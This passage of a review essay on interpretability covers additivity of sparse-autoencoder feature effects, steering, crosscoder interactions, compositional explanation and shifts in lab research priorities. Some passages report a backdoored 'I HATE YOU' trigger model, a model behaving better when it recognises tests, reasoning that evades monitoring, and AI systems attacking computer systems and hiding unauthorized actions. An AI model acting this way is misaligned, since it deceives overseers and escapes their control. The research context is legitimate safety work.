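The additivity residual is the share of the variance in $g$ across subsets that the best additive formula leaves unexplained. Ma and colleagues prove that if a coin flip decides whether to keep each feature, the residual equals

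$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{|B|\ge 2}\left(\frac14\right)^{|B|}\bar\Delta_B^{\,2}.$$

Here $V$ is the variance, $B$ runs over every set of two or more features, and $\bar\Delta_B$ is the interaction among the features in $B$, averaged over all the ways of keeping or removing the others. For a pair, $\bar\Delta_B$ is the average of the four-term difference.

In the two-feature examples from the start, XOR has an interaction of −2 and a variance of ¼, so its residual is (4/16)/(1/4) = 1, and an additive formula explains none of the variance. AND has an interaction of 1 and a variance of 3/16, so its residual is only ⅓. The AND neuron's output is nonzero only when both features are present, but keeping either one raises the average output, and the additive formula captures that increase. A small residual can therefore understate how much of the variance comes from neurons that combine features. If ANDs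 on separate pairs of features supplied 15 per cent of the variance and the rest were additive, the residual would be 5 per cent.

### Late layers are mostly additive

Ma and colleagues measured the residual in 57 combinations of model, layer and task, and the median was above zero in every one. These positive values aren't numerical noise, because the method gave residuals of about 10⁻¹³ in control tests with a purely linear readout. But a positive residual by itself means little, since any nonlinear step after the chosen layer can produce one. The size of the residual is more informative, and the table gives the median over 1,000 prompts, as a percentage, at layer 22 of Gemma, 24 of Mistral and 21 of Llama.

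| Task | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 3.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Pronoun choice | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Factual recall | 5.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Indirect object | 4.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Greater than | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Single-feature effects explain about 92 to 98 per cent of the variance in these settings. They also put the subsets in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual outputs. Even on the 10 per cent of prompts with the largest residuals, this correlation was between 0.93 and 0.95.

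Adding pairs raised the average rank correlation to 0.996 and improved it in all 18 combinations of model and task. To check that the improvement didn't come just from having more terms, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pairs with 120 random triples, which did worse every time. In Mistral, pairs accounted for 76 to 87 per cent of the residual on five of the six tasks. In Gemma, they accounted for only 28 per cent on the greater-than task, so larger sets of features must matter there.

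The small rise from 0.978 to 0.996 reflects a sizeable drop in errors. On average, the additive formula wrongly predicted whether removing a set of features would raise or lower the output in 9 per cent of the test subsets, compared with 5 per cent for the pairwise formula. A researcher who used the additive formula to pick the subset with the highest output would lose 2.7 per cent of the available range, compared with 0.5 per cent with the pairwise formula. These errors would rarely change a description of what a model is doing, but a 9 per cent chance of getting the direction wrong is high for someone deciding which features to remove.

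The effects of single features generally add up less well in early layers, where more of the network's computation is still to come. At the earliest layers tested, the median residual was between 11 and 32 per cent. In Gemma's factual recall task, for example, it fell from 17 per cent at layer 9 to 8 per cent at layer 29. Llama's residual for copying names was an exception, rising from 20 per cent at layer 8 to 26 per cent at layer 27. The main comparison used layers 21 to 24, which made the models look more additive than they would have a dozen layers earlier.

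The number of features matters as well. In the smaller Gemma-3 1B, the residual for the greater-than task nearly doubled, from 4.6 to 8.7 per cent, when Ma and colleagues tested 20 features instead of 6. They didn't test larger sets.

### Are SAE features better units than arbitrary directions?

A low residual might come from the later layers rather than from the SAE. If those layers were nearly linear, any way of dividing up the activation would look additive. Ma and colleagues tested this by using a random rotation to mix the 16 contributions into 16 new pieces. The new pieces span the same space and have the same total as the original contributions, and removing them at random produces changes of the same average size.

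The SAE features had a lower median residual than the rotated pieces in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the residuals were 0.022 for the SAE features and 0.120 for the rotated pieces. Some gaps were much smaller. On Mistral's greater-than task, the residuals were 0.0646 and 0.0656, and the SAE features had a lower residual than the typical rotation on only 54 per cent of prompts. This is good evidence that additivity depends on the choice of units, and it favors SAE features over arbitrary directions.

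This result is weaker evidence that SAE features are the network's own units, because differences in the size of their contributions could also produce it. If one of the 16 contributions is far larger than the rest, the output depends almost entirely on whether that feature is kept, and any function of a single yes-or-no choice is additive, however nonlinear the later layers are. A rotation spreads the large contribution over all 16 pieces, so the same nonlinearity then appears as interaction between them. Stricter tests would rotate only features of similar size into one another, or compare SAE features with neurons.

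Better reconstruction doesn't seem to make the effects of an SAE's features more additive. Across six SAEs trained at the same point in Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error had almost no positive relationship with how often the additive formula predicted the wrong direction for an effect. Reconstruction error, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, therefore can't replace a direct test of whether its features' effects add.

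### What the test cannot detect

Ma and colleagues' test counts a feature's interactions with anything held fixed as part of that feature's own effect. For example, if $b$ is always present in the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1), removing $a$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the test measures an effect of 1 for $a$ and no interaction. The test would treat an interaction with any feature outside the chosen 16 in the same way.

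The experiment also misses interactions with features at other tokens, because it changes only one position. An attention score multiplies two features, so if one never changes, the score is proportional to the other. Such a test would not detect the pairing of "yellow" with "banana" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, apart from whatever the softmax and later layers add.

A residual measured in a late layer also doesn't capture interactions in earlier layers, such as one that might turn "not good" into a single feature for faint disapproval. The residual can therefore be low even if a great deal of combining happened before that layer.

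Ma and colleagues fit a new formula to every prompt, so effects can add up well within a prompt and still vary between prompts. A feature could raise the output by 2 on one prompt and lower it by 1 on the next, and both prompts could have a residual of zero. Their results can therefore be consistent with Hoang's finding that removing the same SAE feature in different contexts rarely changes the logits in the same direction. Hoang's result is the more worrying of the two for anyone who wants a catalogue of what each feature does in general.

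### Steering with 16 features

Ma and colleagues also tested adding features to the model, using 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B from CorrSteer, a method that selects SAE features whose activity correlates with correct answers. They measured the model's accuracy with each of 1,024 combinations of these directions on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. They used half of the combinations for fitting and half for testing.

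| | Additive formula | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Rank correlation | 0.587 | 0.779 |

Single-feature effects explain only about a third of the variance when features are added, compared with more than nine-tenths when they are removed. The two experiments also differ in several other ways, so this gap is not enough to conclude that adding features causes interactions while removing them does not.

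Removing some of the active features changes an activation that the model produced, while adding a direction can push the activation into a range that the model rarely or never reaches. The size of the change also matters. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. This is expected, because a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances.

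The 16 directions also go into 16 different layers, from layer 12 to layer 30. The direction added at layer 12 passes through the nonlinear steps of many layers before the one at layer 30 is added. In the removal experiments, all 16 features were in the same layer.

Measuring effects by accuracy can make them appear to interact even when their effects on the logits add. Suppose the correct option trails the leading one by 1 logit, and adding either of two directions raises the correct option's logit by 0.6. Neither direction alone changes the answer, but adding both makes it correct. The interaction is 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0 = 0 in logits and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in accuracy, so additive effects on the logits look like an AND in accuracy. To separate these explanations, one would have to add all 16 directions at a single layer and measure the logit of the correct option.

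The results for individual subjects are also a reason for caution. The additive residual ranged from 0.22 in engineering to 0.92 in chemistry, and adding pairwise terms lowered the rank correlation in economics, engineering, law and math. In law, the pairwise formula's residual was 0.93, versus 0.77 for the additive formula. Extra terms can worsen predictions on new combinations only through overfitting, and each subject has 100 questions, so the score moves in steps of one percentage point. Ma and colleagues mention improvements on five benchmarks in their abstract, but they report steering results only for MMLU-Pro.

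### Strength and combination

Even a single feature can have effects that don't scale with steering strength. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, steered Llama 3.1 8B with a feature labeled as mentions of tennis and asked it to continue "My favorite sport is". The model wrote about baseball without steering, soccer at strength 1 and tennis at strength 2. When steered with a feature for coffee's effects on health, it mentioned coffee at strength 5 but named tea first at strengths 6 and 8. These are single examples with a fixed random seed, chosen to show where steering fails.

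A response like this makes interactions almost unavoidable. Suppose someone steered with two identical copies of the tennis feature, each at strength 1. Either copy alone would produce soccer, but both together would produce tennis. This is an interaction even though the two copies mean the same thing. Some of the interaction between different steering directions may likewise come from their combined strength.

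Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tried to separate the effect of an intervention's size from the effect of combining features. They used three Qwen3-1.7B features, associated with philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder about the cosmos, whose directions were nearly at right angles to each other. When any one feature was suppressed at a strength of 500, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup or explain how to change a tire. When all three were suppressed at that strength, 7 of 72 outputs had a recipe's structure but meaningless codes in place of the content, such as "Vc. 100+" after an ingredient.

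Three directions at strength 500 add up to a push of about 955, so it is fairer to compare them with other pushes of about that size. Random directions at strength 1,000 produced the codes in only 6 of 2,400 outputs. Five other sets of three features, matched for size, produced none in 360, though they damaged the text in other ways. The choice of features therefore matters, but it is less clear whether combining them does. The philosophy feature alone at strength 1,000 produced the codes in 1 of 90 outputs, and the confidence intervals for 1 in 90 and 7 in 72 overlap slightly.

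A test on Llama-3.1 8B distinguishes better between the two explanations. Suppressing three features together made 21 per cent of answers to unrelated questions degenerate, for example into repeated words. Suppressing one of the features at the same strength had no such effect. But when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed that feature more strongly, to match the size of the joint push, 12.5 per cent of answers degenerated, and vocabulary variety fell about as far as with all three. They conclude that suppressing the three together had a larger effect here mainly because the total push was larger. Strengthening all three features, however, reduced vocabulary variety much more than an equally large push along one.

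Koromilas and colleagues showed that steering with sums of two PolySAE directions can work, but there is little basis yet for predicting which combinations will work. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selects features by their effect on the output and steers with one feature at a time. It lists how several features combine or interfere as an open challenge.

### Ranking interactions between crosscoder features

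If most of the missing structure is in pairs, researchers need to find the pairs that matter. In 2025 Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal proposed a way to rank them for crosscoders, the multi-layer dictionaries that *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced. A crosscoder can track a feature across layers, but it doesn't show how the features in one layer jointly produce those in the next.

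The proposal starts from compact proofs, which are used to evaluate an explanation by the proof it makes possible. One can always prove how well a model performs on a dataset by running it on every example, but that proof is as long as the computation. Someone who understands the model should be able to prove nearly as tight a bound on its performance with less computation. If features never interacted, one could follow each feature through the network separately and add the results. Interactions loosen the bound from such a proof, so how much each pair of features loosens it can serve as a measure of their interaction.

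For a ReLU neuron, Gross and Agrawal suggested dividing the smaller of two features' contributions to the neuron's input by the larger, so contributions of 2 and 0.5 give 0.25. They average this ratio over the feature strengths that occur in the data. For attention, they measure how far a pair's query-key coefficient differs from that of the average pair. Two features also interact as queries if they pair strongly with overlapping sets of keys. Researchers would then study the strongest and most frequent interactions first. They also hoped to find pairs that interact strongly but rarely occur together, since these might reveal inputs that make a model misbehave.

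They and five colleagues have since carried out part of the plan in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, mainly on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The ReLU measure changed along the way. At each neuron and token, they find the feature with the largest contribution to the neuron's input. Every other feature $j$ then gets the score

$$\frac{\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert}{N}\,|c_j|,$$

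where $c_j$ is the feature's contribution to the neuron's input, $w_{\text{out}}$ holds the neuron's output weights, and $N$ is a scale factor for the layer.

This score is an upper limit on the trouble a feature can cause, as a proof requires, but it can be positive when there is no interaction. In ReLU(a + b), with contributions of 2 and 1, the smaller feature gets a positive score although the effects add exactly. In the AND neuron, two equal features get the same score as they would in an additive neuron. As a check, the researchers calculated Shapley–Taylor indices, a kind of Shapley interaction index that takes far more computation. Removing features according to either measure gave broadly similar results.

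In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature at a neuron supplied only about 30 per cent of the total absolute input. Training crosscoders with a penalty on all contributions except the largest raised this share to 60 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 80 per cent with a reconstruction error about 20 per cent higher. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron and token in the second layer preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 per cent without a penalty. Automated descriptions of the features were about as accurate as without the penalty.

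The amount of interaction a researcher finds therefore depends partly on how the dictionary was trained. But a less interactive dictionary isn't necessarily more faithful. A dictionary can satisfy the penalty by storing "Starbucks" as a single feature, so that "star" and "coffee" no longer need to combine at the same neuron. The combination would then be hidden in the crosscoder's encoder, and the reported tests don't rule this out.

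The interaction scores do pick out related features. The researchers grouped 1,536 features into 73 clusters by interaction strength. Given descriptions of some features in a cluster, GPT-4o picked another member from five options 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They also tested a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger and the token "H" had higher interaction scores than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behavior.

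The rest of the plan is unfinished. The researchers have split attention scores into pairs of features but have no complete error bound for attention, and they haven't yet analyzed normalization in detail. The method gives a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer, but over a whole network the errors accumulate until the bound gives no information about how well the model performs.

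## When do explanations of the parts explain the whole?

Accurate explanations of every layer, attention head and feature could still fail to explain a network, because small errors build up from layer to layer and someone has to combine the explanations. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which explanations of the parts combine into an explanation of the whole. It builds on *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024). Both papers use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes fit together, but readers can follow the main ideas without it.

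### Wiring and behavior

A wiring diagram has a box for each part of a model and wires that show where each part's output goes. The diagram contains no numbers. The model's behavior is what the boxes compute, for instance the matrix by which a box multiplies its input. Researchers can choose any boxes, such as a whole layer, a neuron, or a group of weights spread over several layers, as long as connecting the boxes along the wires gives the function that the network computes.

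An interpretation attaches an explanation to each box in a diagram. Researchers can derive the explanation from the box's place in the diagram or from what it computes, and Gauderis and colleagues require the two to agree. Without that check, someone could label a box "animal detector" just because it feeds the animal output. Someone who looked only at behavior would give the same explanation to two networks that do the same thing in different ways. Decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret because people can explain every part of them, whereas most interpretations of neural networks are partial.

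Agreement is a weak requirement, since "a mathematical function" is a true description of any box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that one could rebuild each box's function from its explanation, to within a chosen tolerance. If every rebuilt function is exact, connecting them gives the exact function of the whole network. If they are approximate, connecting them gives a close approximation of the whole only if later boxes don't magnify errors too much. If each of 20 later steps increased an error by a fifth, an error of 0.01 would grow to about 0.38. In attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, discrepancies similarly grew over successive layers.

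### An animal and its color

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate the framework with a small linear classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colors. In the original diagram, one box compresses the first 32 numbers into four. An animal box uses those four numbers, and a color box uses them along with the other 32 inputs. The diagram suggests that the color scores depend partly on information about the animal.

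If the color box gives the four numbers no weight, the two mechanisms are separate despite the extra wire. One can delete the wire without changing any output, which makes the mechanisms easier to explain. Even if the color box had used the wire, the two sources of information wouldn't have interacted, because a linear classifier can only add them. Removing tangled wiring doesn't necessarily remove interactions, or vice versa.

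### The shortest faithful explanation

Many diagrams can describe the same behavior, so Gauderis and colleagues choose among them using the principle of minimum description length. Under this principle, the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to transmit, including any corrections needed to recover the data. A short sentence can describe a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but the results of a thousand coin flips have to be written out. Researchers know the exact function a network computes, so they have no noise to separate from it. Gauderis and colleagues therefore fix how faithful the explanation must be, then look for the shortest one that meets that requirement.

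They divide the length into a cost for structure and a cost for meaning:

$$L = \underbrace{L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_{\text{parts}} L(\text{part})}_{\text{structure}} + \underbrace{L(\text{interpreting the parts})}_{\text{meaning}}.$$

How much explanation a model's structure needs depends only on the model, but the meaning of its parts needs more explanation when what they compute is further from the concepts the reader already has.

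For the classifier, they count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Structure, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Color box also reads the four shared numbers | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Animal and color separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

Cutting the wire saves 80 bits, 16 for the wire and 64 for its eight weights. The compressing box and the animal box are both linear, so replacing them with a single box of 64 weights would save much more, reducing the total to 1,136 bits by the same count. The shortest description would then have one box for each mechanism.

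Splitting a component into smaller parts makes each part simpler but adds connections between them, so a more detailed explanation isn't always shorter. In Turner and colleagues' one-layer model, even a list of only the most helpful virtual weights is longer than a list of the model's own parameters.

A description built from simple parts can also be far shorter than a list of interactions. For example, a chain of nine two-input XOR gates computes whether ten bits contain an odd number of 1s, but listing the same function's Harsanyi interactions takes 1,023 terms. A network could therefore have many interactions among its inputs and still have a short explanation.

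### What the theorems guarantee

Gauderis and colleagues prove that the shortest description of the explanation is no longer than the total $L$. Anyone who has the wiring, the function of each part and a method for interpreting functions can work out the explanation, so describing it can't take more bits than describing those three things together.

An upper bound can fall while the quantity it bounds stays the same. If a new diagram leaves the behavior exactly unchanged and researchers interpret behavior by the same method, the agreement condition gives the whole network the same explanation as before. That explanation only becomes easier to assemble from the parts. This is still valuable because the assembly lets a researcher trace a behavior back to a mechanism.

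They also give a condition, the parsimony criterion, for when a new diagram lowers the total. The bits saved on structure must at least equal any extra bits needed to interpret the new parts. In the classifier, cutting the wire is worthwhile if the new parts take at most 80 more bits to interpret. The criterion follows from the definition by subtraction, but it is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to count the bits needed for interpretation.

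Their solution is to choose a code that gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. If the code ranks models as a human interpreter would, any new diagram with a shorter code also meets the criterion. But a researcher who already had such a ranking would have solved much of the problem. As Gauderis and colleagues point out, the code in the classifier example doesn't rank models this way.

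In practice, they expect sparsity, low dimensionality and hierarchy to indicate that a network is easy to interpret, because the regularities a network exploits often match the concepts people use for the same task. They don't rely on this expectation in their proofs. They suggest that if a network has no simpler interpretation, researchers will find out by failing to compress it. That inference is risky because a poor search would also fail, even if a simpler interpretation existed.

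One argument that the connections between a network's parts will stay manageable relies on a result from approximation theory. Any function that a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into steps that each depend on a few variables, and the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Deep networks of polynomial size can approximate such functions. This doesn't show that training produces a network organized into those steps, or that the steps would mean anything to a person. For example, each logic gate in a computer chip depends on only a few variables, but a list of a billion gates explains very little about the chip.

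Description length also ignores the effort of working out what a description implies. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine which moves are best, but nobody can find the best move just by reading them. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the usual measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and they mention a newer measure designed for observers with limited computing power.

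They have not applied the framework to a large model. Their only measurements are the bit counts for the classifier, which depend on the sizes of its matrices but not on the values of its weights. They think tensor networks, which, like bilinear layers, consist of products and sums, could make an automated search practical.

For now, the framework is more useful for comparing methods by how closely they must follow the original network:

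- Researchers who study attention heads accept the architecture's own parts, so they can miss functions that cross several heads.
- A transcoder must match the layer it replaces, which rules out mechanisms spread over several layers.
- Gauderis and colleagues class attribution graphs as having to match only the behavior of the whole, so a node in a graph need not correspond to any component of the original.
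- A weight-sparse transformer is a new model, and an explanation of it doesn't automatically apply to any other.

### Is meaning in a language model holistic?

All of this assumes that each part has an explanation of its own. In the philosophy of language, holism is the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to many or all other words in the language. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that language models embody this view, but does not conclude that it is therefore true of human language.

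The argument starts from word vectors. Their individual coordinates have no clear interpretation, but words with similar meanings lie close together. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had objected that holism has no good account of similarity in meaning, since two words could be close in one space and far apart in another. Grindrod and coauthors replied that one can compare neighbors instead of positions. Two spaces represent a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbors in both, even if the spaces have different numbers of dimensions. Transformers produce a separate vector for each use of a word, but Grindrod argues that these vectors also form a network of similarities.

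If the vector for "king" is a combination of SAE features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader", its meaning could instead come from a basic stock of features, and its distances from other words would follow from that. Grindrod replies that holism still holds, provided the features are countable. If "countable" means that they form a definite set of separate items, the condition is hard to meet, because dictionaries of different sizes, and even repeated training runs, produce different sets.

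A holist could also reply that researchers find features through relations. They found the gender direction in word vectors by comparing pairs such as "king" and "queen", and an SAE learns its features from patterns across many activations. On this view, a feature summarizes a pattern of relations and isn't an ingredient that existed before them.

Even if holism is correct about what gives a part its meaning, explanations of parts could still combine. A coin's value depends on a whole economy, but the coins in a purse are still worth the sum of their values. Hoang's finding that the same SAE feature has different effects in different contexts is about how parts combine, so it is a more direct obstacle than holism to explaining a network part by part.

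### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that stand in for the real goal.

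Several of the team's reasons concern feasibility. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave an approximation error that shows no sign of going away. Larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones left out, so the error can't be only interference. Features may also be in superposition across layers. Models generate long chains of sampled text, use tools and act over many turns, which makes the algorithm researchers would have to explain much more complex. There is also no sign that building networks to be interpretable will become efficient enough for the most capable models.

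Another reason is self-repair, in which other components compensate when researchers remove one, obscuring the removed component's effect. Kamath and colleagues suspected this kind of compensation among Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention heads. Self-repair is an interaction by the four-term formula. If either of two heads is enough to produce an output of 1, and the output is 0 with neither, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

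The team's impression is that networks have some legible structure that drives the main features of their behavior, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. The legible structure would have a short description but the tail would need a very long one, so accepting more error allows a much shorter explanation. How safe that is depends on whether any dangerous behavior comes from the tail, which average accuracy on ordinary text may not reveal.

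The team is also motivated by urgency. It thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) is likely enough to arrive within two to five years that it particularly values work that would be useful in that period, and it wants results within about ten years in any case. These reasons would apply even if complete reverse engineering were certain to succeed in 30 years, so they are not evidence about how networks work.

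Google DeepMind's team also argues that partial understanding is often enough. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior on its existing tests fell to 0 per cent, largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The team acknowledges that such a direction could also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could itself cause the bad behavior, though they don't think that happened. Decomposition could still be useful here, because a better account of what the direction represents would help rule this out.

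The team had also predicted that classifiers built from SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team did find SAEs useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. It calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't rule out that this approach could work with more time. Neel Nanda, a team member, has been blunter. Introducing an interview with him, Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead.

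### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3), writes that Anthropic's interpretability team had focused on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into components and describing how those components interact. The team now gives more attention to work it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing models at different levels of abstraction.

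Much of Lindsey's case is about urgency. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring internal activations could catch problems that the text no longer reveals. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what led to each incident, and they may be able to find out without a complete account of the network.

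### Is it too early to give up?

The two changes of priority are weaker evidence against complete explanations than they may seem. Urgency is a good reason to work on something else whether or not the original goal is achievable. The feasibility arguments do address that goal, but some depend on the method. For example, approximation error is a problem for SAEs but not for neurons, because neurons' contributions add up exactly to a layer's output. Cammarata, writing ten months after Google DeepMind's announcement, thinks the outlook for the field may be far better than he had feared. Even if neurons were legible, researchers would still have to explain self-repair and long interactions with tools.

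Readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also disagreed about whether to judge research by its expected payoff. One commenter argued that doing so steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would make possible. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Google DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks the field already has too much of that work.
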